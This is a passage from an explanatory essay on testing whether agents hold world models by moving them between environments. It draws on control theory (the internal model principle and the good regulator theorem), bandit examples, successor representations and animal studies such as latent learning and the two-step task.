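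However, I is a poor estimate whenever the room is not settled. Suppose somebody raises the target by 4 degrees in the room where d is 2. The room is now too cold, so I climbs from 2 to 2.66 over the next few steps, although the heat loss hasn't changed. The temperature overshoots the new target by about 1.1 degrees. An agent that had stored the heat loss as a fact about the room would have no reason to revise it. With a suitable rule for using it, that agent could supply 6 units at once and reach the new target in a single step.

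The integral term I also depends on both the room and the heater. If the heater in the first room delivers only nine-tenths of the controller's output, I settles at 5.56 while the heat loss is still 5. The controller has learned the setting that keeps this room at its target with this heater. It could not use that number to work out how fast the room would cool with the heating off.

Any controller that does this job must store something similar. Suppose a controller senses only the indoor temperature and can hold either room exactly at its target. While x stays at 0, it must supply 5 units in the first room and 2 in the second. The observation is the same in both rooms, so the controller's internal state must differ. When the controller moves from the first room to the second with x at 0, nothing it senses has changed yet, so it supplies 5 units again and the room overshoots. It therefore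 has a transplant gap if the score penalises any error.

A controller with no memory can avoid the gap only by giving up accuracy in one of the rooms. With the fixed rule u = −0.5x + 5, it would keep the first room exactly at the target temperature but let the second settle 6 degrees too warm, whether or not it had been in another room before.

Control theorists call the general form of this argument the internal model principle. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the best-known version in the 1970s for linear systems, whose rules involve only sums and fixed multiples of their variables. They showed that if a controller brings the error to zero, and still does so after small changes in the system, such as a slightly weaker heater, it must use feedback from the quantity it regulates and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances. Sontag notes in *Adaptation Implies Internal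 Model* that some extra condition like robustness is essential, because a system whose output is always zero has no error to correct, yet contains nothing that could generate the disturbances.

In the heating example, the disturbance d stays the same from one step to the next. The controller contains a copy of that rule, because I also stays the same when x is 0. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) describes integral control as the clearest historical success of regulation theory. Its internal model can generate any constant signal, and such a model is necessary, and often sufficient, for coping with any constant disturbance. If the heat loss instead rose by 0.1 at every step, the temperature would settle permanently 1 degree below target, and the controller would need a second stored quantity to correct the error.

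The model that the principle requires is therefore built in. Even before it has been in any room, every copy of the controller contains the rule that heat loss is constant, and this rule is equally true in A and B. The controller learns the value 5 in A. A transplant test detects this value but would miss the rule, which Francis and Wonham proved necessary.

Later versions of the principle cover much more than linear systems. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states it using only sets and functions. He assumes that the whole system eventually reaches its target and stays there, and that the controller receives outside input only when the system is off target. He also assumes detectability, meaning that someone watching only the controller's states could work out the state of the outside world. Under these assumptions, he proves that once the system is on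 target, the controller's dynamics faithfully copy those of the outside world. He calls this only a "primitive" sort of intelligence and leaves learning as an open question.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. The explainer *The Internal Model Principle* points out that an analyst can satisfy detectability by merging any states of the world that the controller never treats differently. Two rooms with the same heat loss but different wallpaper would count as one. The copy is then faithful partly because the analyst has removed everything the controller ignores.

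Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, question the requirement that the controller run on its own while the system is on target. A controller that keeps a room within a degree of its target despite random draughts must keep reacting to them, so the theorem doesn't cover it. They also find it hard to justify the standard version's assumption that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Without that assumption, they can show only that the controller models the whole system, including itself. With or without it, the model is a mapping that an outside theorist draws between two systems, and it need not correspond to any particular mechanism in the controller.

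The heating controller's gap correctly shows that it stored something in A that was specific to A. The result is a false alarm if the experimenter takes the gap to show that the controller could predict the results of different heating plans. Under the loose definition of a model used here, the controller is a borderline case, because I can be used to make accurate predictions in a settled room, but only when combined with a law that the controller never represents.

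### The good regulator theorem

The internal model principle applies to controllers that work by correcting errors. Conant and Ashby (1970) made a broader claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. As a corollary, they argued that a brain that regulates its owner's survival successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment. If that were right, any agent that did well enough would have a model, and we would hardly need a transplant test to detect it.

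In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the state of a system, S, varies at random. A regulator gives a response, R, which may depend on S, and S and R together determine the outcome, Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so R is a function of S.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator's responses sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. Moving probability from the less common outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy, so the regulator would do better by always choosing a response that leads to the more common outcome. All the responses an optimal regulator gives in one state must therefore lead to the same outcome. The choice between them makes no difference, so the simplest optimal regulator uses only one in each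 state.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. In one of them, the regulator tosses a coin to choose between two responses that lead to different outcomes. One outcome then has a probability of 5/6 and the other 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always gives the better response, the outcome is certain and the entropy is zero.

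Prediction, memory and learning do not appear in the theorem. Wentworth's criticism, described earlier, is that the theorem shows only an equivalence between the regulator and one that reconstructs the system's variables. The explainer adds the simpler objection that a function of S may be constant. If one response produces the same outcome in every state, a regulator that always gives that response is optimal and as simple as possible, but its behaviour carries no information about the system.

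Conant and Ashby observed that there seemed to be as many possible definitions of a model as of isomorphism, and that one might make almost any claim like theirs true by adjusting the definitions. Their definition requires only that the regulator's actions be the system's actions "as seen through a mapping".

Commenters on the explainer also dispute whether the theorem covers thermostats. Richard Kennaway objects that an ordinary thermostat senses the room temperature, which is Z, and has no access to the outdoor conditions, which are S. Others reply that the temperature it senses results from earlier steps, so the diagram could be repeated for each moment and the copies chained together. Kennaway rejects this because the causes still run in a loop, and he points out that precise temperature controllers work by feedback, with no obvious model.

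Conant and Ashby had considered the distinction. They regarded working from errors as primitive, because the regulator can react to a disturbance only after it has had some effect, so some variation in the outcome always remains. They preferred regulators that sense the disturbance itself. In their example, a cow in a stream of icy air begins to warm itself when its skin senses the cold, before its blood temperature has fallen. They believed the theorem applied to both methods, though it established a weaker kind of modelling for regulators that work from errors.

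A heating controller of the preferred type would measure the heat loss d and supply heat u = d − x. It would bring any room from any starting temperature to its target in one step and hold it there. Its response is a function of the system's state, so it is a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. But it stores nothing, so its transplant gap is zero.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. The observer supplies this interpretation and the beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem also covers agents that seem to have no model. Every successful regulator has a model in this sense, even if it stores nothing, so having such a model does not imply a transplant gap.

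## When does an agent with a model pass unnoticed?

A householder who knows the old house well may lose almost nothing by moving to the draughtier one. They can correct their estimate of heat loss after watching the thermometer for an hour, and one chilly morning barely changes a whole winter's score. A small gap in score, or none, is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned nothing.

### Relearning before the loss adds up

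Suppose an agent in the two-lever game starts on the left and changes levers after M misses in a row. When it moves from A to B, it wastes M pulls on the left lever, unless the task ends first. The native agent wasted its M pulls at the beginning, so it has none left to waste unless the move comes very early. As long as M is at most half of N, the gap is the smallest of M, k and N − k. For a task of 20 steps, this gives:

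| Agent | Move after step 2 | Move after step 10 | Move after step 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes levers after 1 miss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes levers after 5 misses | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Commits after its first pull | 18 | 10 | 2 |

All three agents enter B ready to pull the left lever because it gave rewards in A. After a move at step 10, their gaps are 1, 5 and 10. Agents that give up old information more slowly have larger gaps, so an agent that learns well can appear to have learned less than one that is slow to adapt.

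A fixed loss is also harder to detect in a longer run. If the good lever pays on nine pulls in ten, the scores of two agents that always pull it will differ by chance. The standard deviation of that difference is 1.3 over 10 pulls and 13.4 over 1,000. To bring the standard error down to half a point, an experimenter needs about 7 pairs of 10-pull runs or about 720 pairs of 1,000-pull runs. Scoring only the first few steps after the move works better for an agent that relearns quickly. On the first pull alone, the native switching agent scores 1 and the moved one scores 0.

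*Demonstrating the Continual Learning Capabilities and Practical Application of Discrete-Time Active Inference* (2024) shows how much it matters when the agent's score is measured. Its agent holds explicit beliefs about how hidden states produce observations, and it spent 20 trials in each environment. After some of those relationships changed, its score dropped steeply and then climbed, but didn't regain its old maximum. In another environment with more changes, the score had passed that maximum by the 18th trial, so someone who looked only at the last few trials there would have seen no sign of the disruption.

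Asking an agent for its predictions can reveal a model that its score doesn't show. *SNN-Based Online Learning of Concepts and Action Laws in an Open World* (2024) kept an agent in one room for 2,048 steps, then opened a door and asked the agent every 100 steps what it would find if it moved north or south. The agent's only clue to its location was a sound. It learned to predict a wall to the north. When the sound moved, it dropped that prediction and learned to predict a wall to the south, after very few relevant experiences.

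### Two agents with the same policy

The agent that changes levers after one miss scores 10 as a native of B and 9 when moved there. Another agent is Bayesian and knows that exactly one lever pays at any time, and that the paying lever changes on one step in fifty. Before its first pull, it gives each lever an even chance of paying and breaks the tie by pulling left.

Pulling either lever reveals which one was paying, because a miss on one means it was the other. That lever will pay on the next step with probability 0.98. Since either pull gives the agent the same information, it gains nothing by exploring. It therefore repeats a pull that paid and switches after a miss, exactly as the switching agent does.

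Both agents have a gap of 1. Because they take the same action after every history, their gaps would stay equal even if the experimenter changed the moment of the move, its direction or the rewards on the levers. (The small chance of a change is essential. An agent that was certain the paying lever never changed would have assigned probability zero to what it sees after the move, and Bayes' rule would give it no answer.)

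This coincidence also arises in a well-studied engineering problem. *On Myopic Sensing for Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access* (Zhao, Krishnamachari and Liu, 2007) considers a radio that can try one channel per time slot. Each channel is good or bad independently of the others. A good channel stays good with probability p11, and a bad one becomes good with probability p01. The radio can use Bayes' rule to track the probability that each channel is good.

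If p11 is larger than p01, all these probabilities soon lie between the two values. A success raises the chosen channel's probability to p11, the highest possible, and a failure lowers it to p01, the lowest. With two channels, the radio should therefore stay after a success and switch after a failure. Zhao and colleagues prove that this policy is best over the whole task, not just for the next slot. Following it requires knowing only which of p11 and p01 is larger, not their values. If p01 is larger, the radio should stay after a failure and switch after a success.

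Noise can break the equivalence. Zhao and Krishnamachari (2008), in *Structure and Optimality of Myopic Policy in Opportunistic Access with Noisy Observations*, extend the result to radios that sometimes mistake a good channel for a bad one. For channels that tend to stay good, the simple rule is guaranteed to match the Bayesian choice only if the probability of this mistake is below

(1 − p11) p01 / [p11 (1 − p01)].

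With p11 at 0.9 and p01 at 0.2, the limit is about 2.8%. Suppose a good lever fails on one pull in ten. An agent with no earlier information pulls right and misses, pulls left and wins, then pulls left and misses. By Bayes' rule, the left lever now has a 53% chance of being good and the right lever 50%. A Bayesian agent that allows for such failures pulls left again, while the switching agent pulls right.

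### Is one remembered fact a model?

The switching agent remembers only which lever to pull next. After the first pull, the Bayesian agent's belief also has only two possible values, 0.98 for left or 0.98 for right, so both agents learn the same single bit during the task.

The definition of a model used here requires stored information from which the agent itself could predict the results of its actions. The Bayesian agent can do this because it has built-in knowledge of how the levers work. It can predict that the other lever will give no reward, and if its task changed to avoiding rewards, it could pull that lever at once. Nothing in the switching agent connects its stored bit, "left", with an outcome, although anyone who knew that exactly one lever gives a reward could use that bit to make a prediction. The bit is better described as a learned setting, like the number I in the heating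 controller.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues (an earlier version appeared as *General agents need world models*, 2025) applies to agents that perform well on a sufficiently diverse set of goals. The lever game has only one goal, so the theorem doesn't settle the matter.

### Knowledge that makes no difference to the score

An agent may also already have models of both environments. A manufacturer could give a heating controller the laws of both the householder's snug first house and the draughty second one. If it is 10 degrees warmer indoors than out, an hour without heating cools the snug house by 1 degree and the draughty one by 2, so the controller needs one reading to tell which house it is in. If the front door displayed the type of house, the controller wouldn't need that reading, and its gap would be zero.

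Zhou (2019) recommends a learned version of this strategy for robots. The policy first probes a new environment to work out how it behaves, then exploits what it has found, rather than ignoring the differences between environments. If the probing is quick, such an agent should have a small gap. An experimenter would be right to conclude from this that the agent had learned little about A in particular, but wrong to conclude that it had no model at all.

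Sometimes the environments differ only where the agent never goes. Suppose a delivery robot has an accurate map of a building, including a door in the east wing that is open in A and locked in B. If it works only in the west wing after the move, it never reaches the door, and the error on its map doesn't affect its performance. If it also never visited the east wing before the move, it would have reached the same internal state in A as in B, so the gap must be zero whatever the rest of the map contains.

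An agent can also learn something its current task doesn't reward. Someone might know exactly how fast their house cools but leave the heating on a timer. The classic example is rats that explore a maze before it contains any food. The experiments on them belong with the evidence on planning.

A cautious planner is harder to detect, because it does use its model. Suppose a householder has to get the house to at least 18 degrees by seven in the morning, and it is at 16 whenever the heating comes on. In a snug house, one hour of heating gives exactly 18, so the householder calculates a six o'clock start and moves it two hours earlier to be safe. After moving to a draughty house, the householder still starts at four, and three hours of heating gives 18.4. A native of the draughty house would calculate that three hours are needed, add the same two-hour margin, and start at two. Both succeed every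 morning, so the gap is zero, even though the newcomer's calculation is wrong. If the score also subtracted fuel, the newcomer would do better than the native.

*World Models* (2018) describes a trained agent with a similar safety margin. It learned to dodge fireballs in a simulation of the video game Doom, generated by a neural network that couldn't keep track of the number of monsters. In the real game it survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, well above the 750 required and much longer than in the simulation, which was noisier and harder. Its policy worked in both places, so moving the agent revealed little about what it had learned in the simulation.

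### When newcomers do better

The committing agent had a negative gap in environment C, meaning that outsiders did better than natives, because natives usually gave up on the better lever after one unlucky pull. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage for outsiders among trained agents. The name comes from the idea that a tennis player might prepare better for a windy match by practising indoors.

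The experiments used 60 variants of simplified Atari games, with 33 of PacMan, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. The agents learned by Q-learning or SARSA, two methods that keep a table of the reward to expect from each action in each state. One group trained in the original game, and the other in a version where random noise changed the probabilities of what happens next, sometimes allowing moves that were impossible in the original. Both groups were tested in the noisy version. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, with 10 test episodes after every 10 of training, and each result is an average over 500 agents.

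On one PacMan grid with a randomly moving ghost, the outsiders scored higher than the home-trained agents at both noise levels tested, for both learning methods and both ways of exploring (p < 0.001). Outsiders also scored higher on several other PacMan grids, and did as well or better in Pong and Breakout. The advantage extended beyond artificial noise, since agents trained with randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts all along. In a longer version of the paper, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) report consistent results for deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, using 50 agents and 10,000 episodes.

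With 500 agents in each average, even a small difference can reach that level of significance, and the paper plots the mean scores without listing them. Agents trained in a different environment from the test also didn't always score higher. On a different PacMan grid, Q-learning agents that trained without noise did worse than those that trained in the test environment.

Bono and colleagues tried to explain these results by comparing which actions the two groups of agents had tried in each state. The groups' exploration differed more where the home-trained agents won than where the outsiders won. The paper also reports correlations of 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong between this difference in exploration and the outsiders' advantage. As the paper defines these quantities, positive correlations would mean that the outsiders' advantage grew as the groups' exploration differed more, which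 contradicts the first finding, so a sign may be reversed.

The agents trained first and were tested separately, so this was not a mid-task transplant. But if we count training as the time before the move, the newcomer scored higher than the native in these cases. An agent could therefore have false information about B and still show no gap. A PacMan agent from the quiet game might misjudge the ghosts but know the maze better than a native, and the two effects could cancel out.

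Averaging over several environments can hide a loss in the same way. If the experimenter moves the committing agent to B once and to C eleven times, the expected gaps add up to 10 − 11 × 0.9 = 0.1, or less than 0.01 per run. Reporting B and C separately would reveal both effects. Within a single environment, recording the gap at each step can help, because a newcomer's mistakes may come early and its advantages later.

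### When the environment makes up for mistakes

A loss can also disappear because something in B corrects it. Daniel Filan gives an example in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He is criticizing definitions that say a system optimizes for a goal if the goal would do worse with the system missing or scrambled. Filan imagines himself playing Go well, unaware that the master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan starts to play badly, or vanishes, Shin will take over and play even better. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but he is clearly not trying to lose.

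Suppose a player has spent months studying one opponent's habits, and the experimenter moves the player to a match against a different opponent. A native who has studied the new opponent wins 60% of games. The newcomer, who expects the old opponent's habits, would win only 30% unaided. But a master takes over in half of the newcomer's games and wins 90% of those, while the newcomer wins 30% of the rest. The newcomer's side wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of its games, so the gap between native and newcomer is zero. If the master took over more often, the gap would be negative.

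A reply to Filan disputes the example on the grounds that, if the player's goal is for that side to win, failing to let Shin play is a shortcoming in pursuing it. The player may have a different goal, such as winning without help. For the transplant test, this dispute is about what to score. A count of the side's wins would accurately show no loss, but it measures the player and the master together. To measure the player alone, the experimenter can keep the master away or count every takeover as a defeat. A backup heater that comes on whenever a room gets too cold would hide a householder's mistakes in the same way, unless the score included the fuel it used.

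Filan thinks *The ground of optimization* handles his example better. It defines optimization as a system's tendency to reach a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbances. The master makes a win more robust to disturbances. But a transplant is also a disturbance, and if the system recovers from it because of the master, the recovery is little evidence of what the player has learned.

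### Choosing the second environment and the moment of the move

In the original lever game, B contradicts a belief that an agent can correct with one pull. A different B may contradict something the agent took longer to learn. Consider an agent that knows exactly one lever pays at a time but has to learn how often the paying lever changes. It starts by treating every rate of change as equally likely. After seeing the paying lever stay the same s times and change c times, it estimates the chance of a change on the next step as (c + 1)/(s + c + 2). It predicts a change only when this estimate is above one half.

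After ten steps in A, this agent has seen nine chances for the lever to change, and it never did, so the agent's estimate is 1/11. When it moves to B, it misses once on the left, concludes that the levers have swapped and earns 9 points on the right. Its gap is 1, the same as the switching agent's.

In environment D, the left lever gives a point on odd steps and the right lever on even ones. A native learner discovers this after one miss and scores on every step from the third onwards. The moved learner arrives at step 11, pulls the left lever and earns a point. For the rest of the task it expects the last rewarded lever to be rewarded again, and is wrong every time. By the last pull, after eight changes, its estimate of the chance of a change has risen only to 9/20. The switching agent does badly in D wherever it has been before, because it is always one step behind.

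| Agent | Native in B | Moved to B | Gap in B | Native in D | Moved to D | Gap in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches after a miss | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Learns how often the lever changes | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

So the experimenter should choose an environment where the information the agent is suspected of holding matters, takes time to correct and leads to a different action. *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly generates training tasks and selects them by how much an agent's score changes after it has had time to "think". An experimenter could similarly try many environments on a reference agent whose learned model is known, and keep those that produce the largest gap.

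Testing an agent with a built-in model requires an environment that the designer didn't foresee. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* similarly suggests exposing lookup tables by enlarging the class of environments until the agent meets observations that the table has no row for.

A large drop in score doesn't by itself make an environment suitable. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several kinds of change in a grid world. The success rate was 0.687 with no change, 0.616 when the obstacles began to move, 0.522 when only the agents' starting positions changed, and 0.479 when the way agents observed the grid changed. New starting positions don't change the grid's rules, and matching the environment states would remove their effect from the gap.

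The best time to move the agent depends on how it weighs old evidence against new. If the learner goes to D after step 2, it has seen only one chance for a change, and it misses three times before it starts to predict the alternation. Its gap is 3 over 18 steps, compared with 9 over 10 steps if it moves after step 10. The learner becomes harder to correct the longer it stays in A, whereas the committing agent loses most after an early move. An experimenter who doesn't know which kind of agent is under test may therefore miss a gap by testing only one move time instead of several.

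## Does a gap show planning, or only stored habits?

Even a large transplant gap doesn't show that an agent was planning. An agent can produce exactly the same gap by remembering how much reward each of its actions has brought, without any information about what state each one leads to.

### Different memories, same gap

Suppose a building has two doors. The left door opens onto a passage to a red room, and the right door opens onto a passage to a blue room. On each step of the task, an agent chooses a door, walks to the room and collects any food there. In environment A, the red room holds food worth 1 point and the blue room is empty. In environment B, the food is in the blue room instead. The task has 20 steps, and the agent moves from A to B after the tenth.

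One agent keeps a stored action value for each door, which is a running estimate of the reward from choosing it. Both values start at 0.5. After each trip, the agent updates the value of the door it used:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward − old value).

The agent always chooses the door with the higher value, or the left door if they are equal. Ten rewarded trips in A raise the left door's value to 0.95. After the move, three empty trips lower it to 0.76, 0.61 and then 0.48. Because 0.48 is less than the right door's 0.5, the agent switches and earns 7 points in B. A native switches after its first trip and earns all 10 points on its last ten trips, so the gap is 3.

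The other agent plans using a map of the building. It stores an estimate of the food in each room and no values for the doors. Each estimate starts at 0.5 and follows the same updating rule. Before each trip, the agent predicts which room each door leads to and compares the estimates for those rooms. Its estimate for the red room always equals the first agent's value for the left door, so the two agents make the same choices and have the same gap.

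Reinforcement-learning researchers call an agent model-free if it learns values directly from rewards, and model-based if it works them out from a model. Psychologists make a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed actions. The stored action value of 0.95 is a prediction of the reward from the left door, but it contains no information about the passage or the red room.

The scores match because every trip gives information about both a door and a room. An experimenter can tell the agents apart by letting them learn about one part of the environment and then testing a choice they make elsewhere, before they can learn from its result.

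### Changing what an outcome is worth

Suppose the experimenter moves both agents to B after ten trips, but first carries each of them straight into the red room three times, without using a door. The room is empty each time. The planner's estimate for it falls to 0.48, so the planner chooses the right door on its next trip and finds the food. It earns 10 points, and its gap disappears. The other agent hasn't used the left door since the move, so the door's value is still 0.95. It wastes three trips as before, and its gap remains 3. (Giving the natives the same visits wouldn't change their choices.)

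Outcome devaluation, a standard experiment with rats, changes the worth of the food itself. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the usual design. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenter then makes one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. Afterwards, the animal can press either lever, but neither delivers food. An animal that predicts which pellets each lever yields should now prefer the lever for the other flavour. One that relies on stored values should show no preference, because neither lever's stored value has changed.

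The test has to be run without food, because if the levers still delivered pellets, the animal could learn from the unpleasant taste to avoid one lever, without having predicted anything. It also needs two levers, because with only one, a drop in pressing might just mean that the animal had lost interest in the task.

Newly trained animals generally pass this test, but after extensive training under suitable conditions they may go on pressing for food they no longer want. Brain lesions also change the result, according to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017). Rodents with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, a region deep in the brain, fail to adjust after devaluation, while those with damage to the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum still adjust, even after extensive training. A transplant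 could therefore reduce performance equally in an animal that has just learned a task and one that has practised it for months, but for different reasons.

### The successor representation

An agent can pass a devaluation test without planning if it has a kind of memory that falls between stored values and a full model. The successor representation, introduced by Peter Dayan, stores how often the agent expects to visit each state in the future. Let M(s, s′) be the expected number of visits to state s′ for an agent that starts in s, with each visit multiplied by a discount γ for every step of delay. The value of s is then

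V(s) = sum over all s′ of M(s, s′) × w(s′),

where w(s′) is the reward the agent expects in s′.

In the building, with γ at 1, an agent that takes the left door expects one visit to the left passage, one to the red room and none to the blue room. After ten trips in A, it expects a reward of 0.95 in the red room, so the left door is also worth 0.95. Three visits to the empty room lower both numbers to 0.48, and the agent chooses the right door. It makes the same choice as the planner, but by multiplying and adding stored numbers, without tracing any route.

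To tell these two agents apart, the experimenter can leave the food alone and change where the passages lead. Suppose that after ten trips in A, the left passage leads to the blue room and the right passage to the red room. The experimenter places each agent in each passage once and lets it walk to the end. The planner corrects its plan and chooses the right-hand door. The agent with the successor representation learns that the left passage leads to the blue room, but its stored forecast for the left door still includes a visit to the red room, so it goes left.

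The reason is in the updating rule. When the agent moves from s to s′, it changes only the row of forecasts for s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[1_s + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)],

where α is a learning rate and 1_s is a row with a 1 for s and a 0 for every other state. News about the passage therefore reaches the forecast for the door only when the agent walks through the door again. The table gives each agent's values for the left and right doors. The right door is the better choice in both cases.

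| Agent | Food moved to the blue room | Passages changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | 0.95 and 0.50, goes left | 0.95 and 0.50, goes left |
| Successor representation | 0.48 and 0.50, goes right | 0.96 and 0.40, goes left |
| Planner | 0.48 and 0.50, goes right | 0.40 and 0.96, goes right |

Russek and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes. After an agent with a successor representation had explored a maze at random, the researchers repeatedly placed it at a rewarded spot. It could then immediately take the shortest path there from the start. In another maze, they blocked the agent's usual path and let it discover the barrier only from the neighbouring square. Back at the start, it headed for the barrier again, while a planner took the detour. No choice of learning rate or other settings made the agent take the detour.

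It also adapts to changed rewards only within limits, because the forecasts depend on how the agent has been behaving. Suppose the right passage led to a green room as well as the blue one, and the agent had always turned towards the blue. Its forecast for the right door would not include visits to the green room. If food appeared in the green room, the forecast would give the agent no reason to choose the right door, whereas a planner would have one.

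*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a similar test of people. Participants see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final stimuli swapped, and choose between the two starting stimuli. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites work by Momennejad and colleagues as evidence that people, too, struggle when the transitions change. But Russek and colleagues point to some early evidence that animals can take a detour correctly, so this kind of memory is unlikely to explain everything animals do.

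Even an agent that passes both tests may not plan at the moment of choice. In a method called Dyna, an agent updates its stored values between real experiences by training on remembered or simulated ones. After learning that the left passage has become worthless, it could replay its memory of walking from the left door into that passage and lower the door's value. With enough replay, it would choose like a planner. Its stored transitions count as a model, but when it reaches the doors it only has to compare their stored values.

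### Latent learning

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known experiment on learning without reward in 1930. Three groups of rats ran through a maze every day. A textbook figure from Macmillan summarises the results. One group found food at the end from the first day, and its errors fell steadily. Another never found food and kept making many errors. The third found food only from day 11, and its errors fell sharply on day 12. Tolman concluded that these rats had already formed a cognitive map of the maze but did not show it until there was food to find.

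The speed of the change is the main evidence against stored values. An agent that stores only values would have learned little in ten days without reward, so after its first meal it should have improved about as slowly as the rats that had food from the start.

Rats that know a maze may also be calmer in it, which could speed up learning even without a map. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn that helps to rule out this explanation. Two of the five groups of rats got used to confinement but did not explore the maze, and they later learned more slowly than rats that had explored it without food. The best learners were rats whose unrewarded trips had always ended where food would later appear.

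Sutherland and Linggard found something similar with rats that had to swim to a hidden platform. Rats that had first experienced the platform in the wrong place took longer to find it than rats that had only been in another pool, but after finding it they soon did better than the others. Their earlier experience seems to have given them both misleading knowledge of the platform's position and useful knowledge of the pool.

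None of this requires a planner. Menezes and colleagues simulated latent learning with a neural network that learned a successor representation. The network explored a maze for 50 trials without reward, then completed 50 trials with a reward at the goal. Averaged over 30 simulations, it learned to reach the goal faster than an agent that had not explored. As with the rats, exploration helped most when the unrewarded trials had ended at the future goal.

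*Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a human version in which Gläscher and colleagues taught people where each first choice in a two-stage task tended to lead, and only then told them the rewards. People used this knowledge at first, but planning soon influenced their choices less. The review argues that only model-based control could have produced the early choices. A successor representation could in principle have produced them too, because the rewards were the only new information.

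### The two-step task

An animal's first choices after devaluation are the most informative, so experimenters get little data. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that repeats the test on every trial. A person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b otherwise, while B does the reverse. In either state, the person then chooses between two options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

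Rare transitions best distinguish planning from stored habits. Suppose a person chooses A, lands in b and wins. If the person stores a value for each symbol, A's value rises and they should choose A again. A planner instead raises its estimate for b, which B usually leads to. If that estimate rises by 0.2, the planner's value for A rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and its value for B by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so it becomes more likely to switch to B.

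Seventeen people each did 201 trials. Overall, a win made them more likely to repeat their first choice (p < 10⁻⁸), as expected from stored values. But the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare (p < 0.00005), as expected from planning. Fourteen people showed the first effect, 10 showed the second and 7 showed both. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that mixed the two methods, and the median weights were 61% for stored values and 39% for planning.

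The task doesn't distinguish a planner from an agent that has learned a successor representation. Such an agent would store 0.7 expected visits to a and 0.3 to b for symbol A, and the reverse for B, so after a rare win it would do the same calculation as the planner.

### Habits that imitate planning

Akam and colleagues showed that simpler habits can also look like planning in this task. Their "reward-as-cue" agent treats the result of the last trial as a signal for the next choice. It learns four responses: choose A after a win in a or a loss in b, and choose B after a win in b or a loss in a. After choosing A and winning in b, it switches to B, as a planner tends to. But this response is automatic, and the agent doesn't predict where B will lead.

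A more sophisticated "latent-state" agent uses all its past results to infer which place, a or b, is currently better. It then applies a fixed rule, such as choosing A when a is better. This agent has beliefs about something it can't observe, so it stores more than action values, but it still doesn't compare the predicted results of its actions.

Akam and colleagues simulated the original task and a simplified version to compare how often these strategies win. The simplified version has one option in each second-stage state, common transitions on 80% of trials, and win probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that occasionally swap between the states. In the original task, a planner won on 55.7% of trials and an agent with stored values on 55.8%, both little better than the 50% from random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports that planning brings no advantage in the original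 task. In the simplified version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the agent with stored values on 59.4%, while the latent-state agent did about as well as the planner. Comparing scores would therefore not distinguish planning from stored values in the original task, or planning from a good habit in the simplified one.

The usual analysis can mislead too. In the simplified task, an agent that used only stored values produced the pattern that researchers take as a sign of planning, even though the transitions had no effect on how it learned. The agent was more likely to choose the better symbol when it already strongly preferred it, and choosing that symbol made common wins and rare losses more likely. The preference then carried over to the next trial, where it looked like a response to what had just happened. Controlling for whether each choice was the better one removed this false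 sign of planning, but it didn't expose the reward-as-cue or latent-state agents.

These results don't overturn the conclusion of Daw and colleagues. The false pattern was very weak in the original task, and Akam and colleagues consider the evidence strong that people who have been told how the task works do plan. The problem is more serious for animals, which need thousands of trials and so have time to discover a habit that works. Analysing the influence of earlier trials can help distinguish a planner, whose choices reflect them, from the reward-as-cue agent, which responds only to the last trial. The latent-state agent is harder to distinguish from a planner, but Akam and colleagues could do it by checking which model best fitted the full sequence of choices.

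Changing the task may be more reliable. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. After a swap, A usually leads to b, so a win in a no longer means A is the right choice. An agent that tracks where each symbol leads can adapt to this, but a fixed habit will fail.

### Local changes for artificial agents

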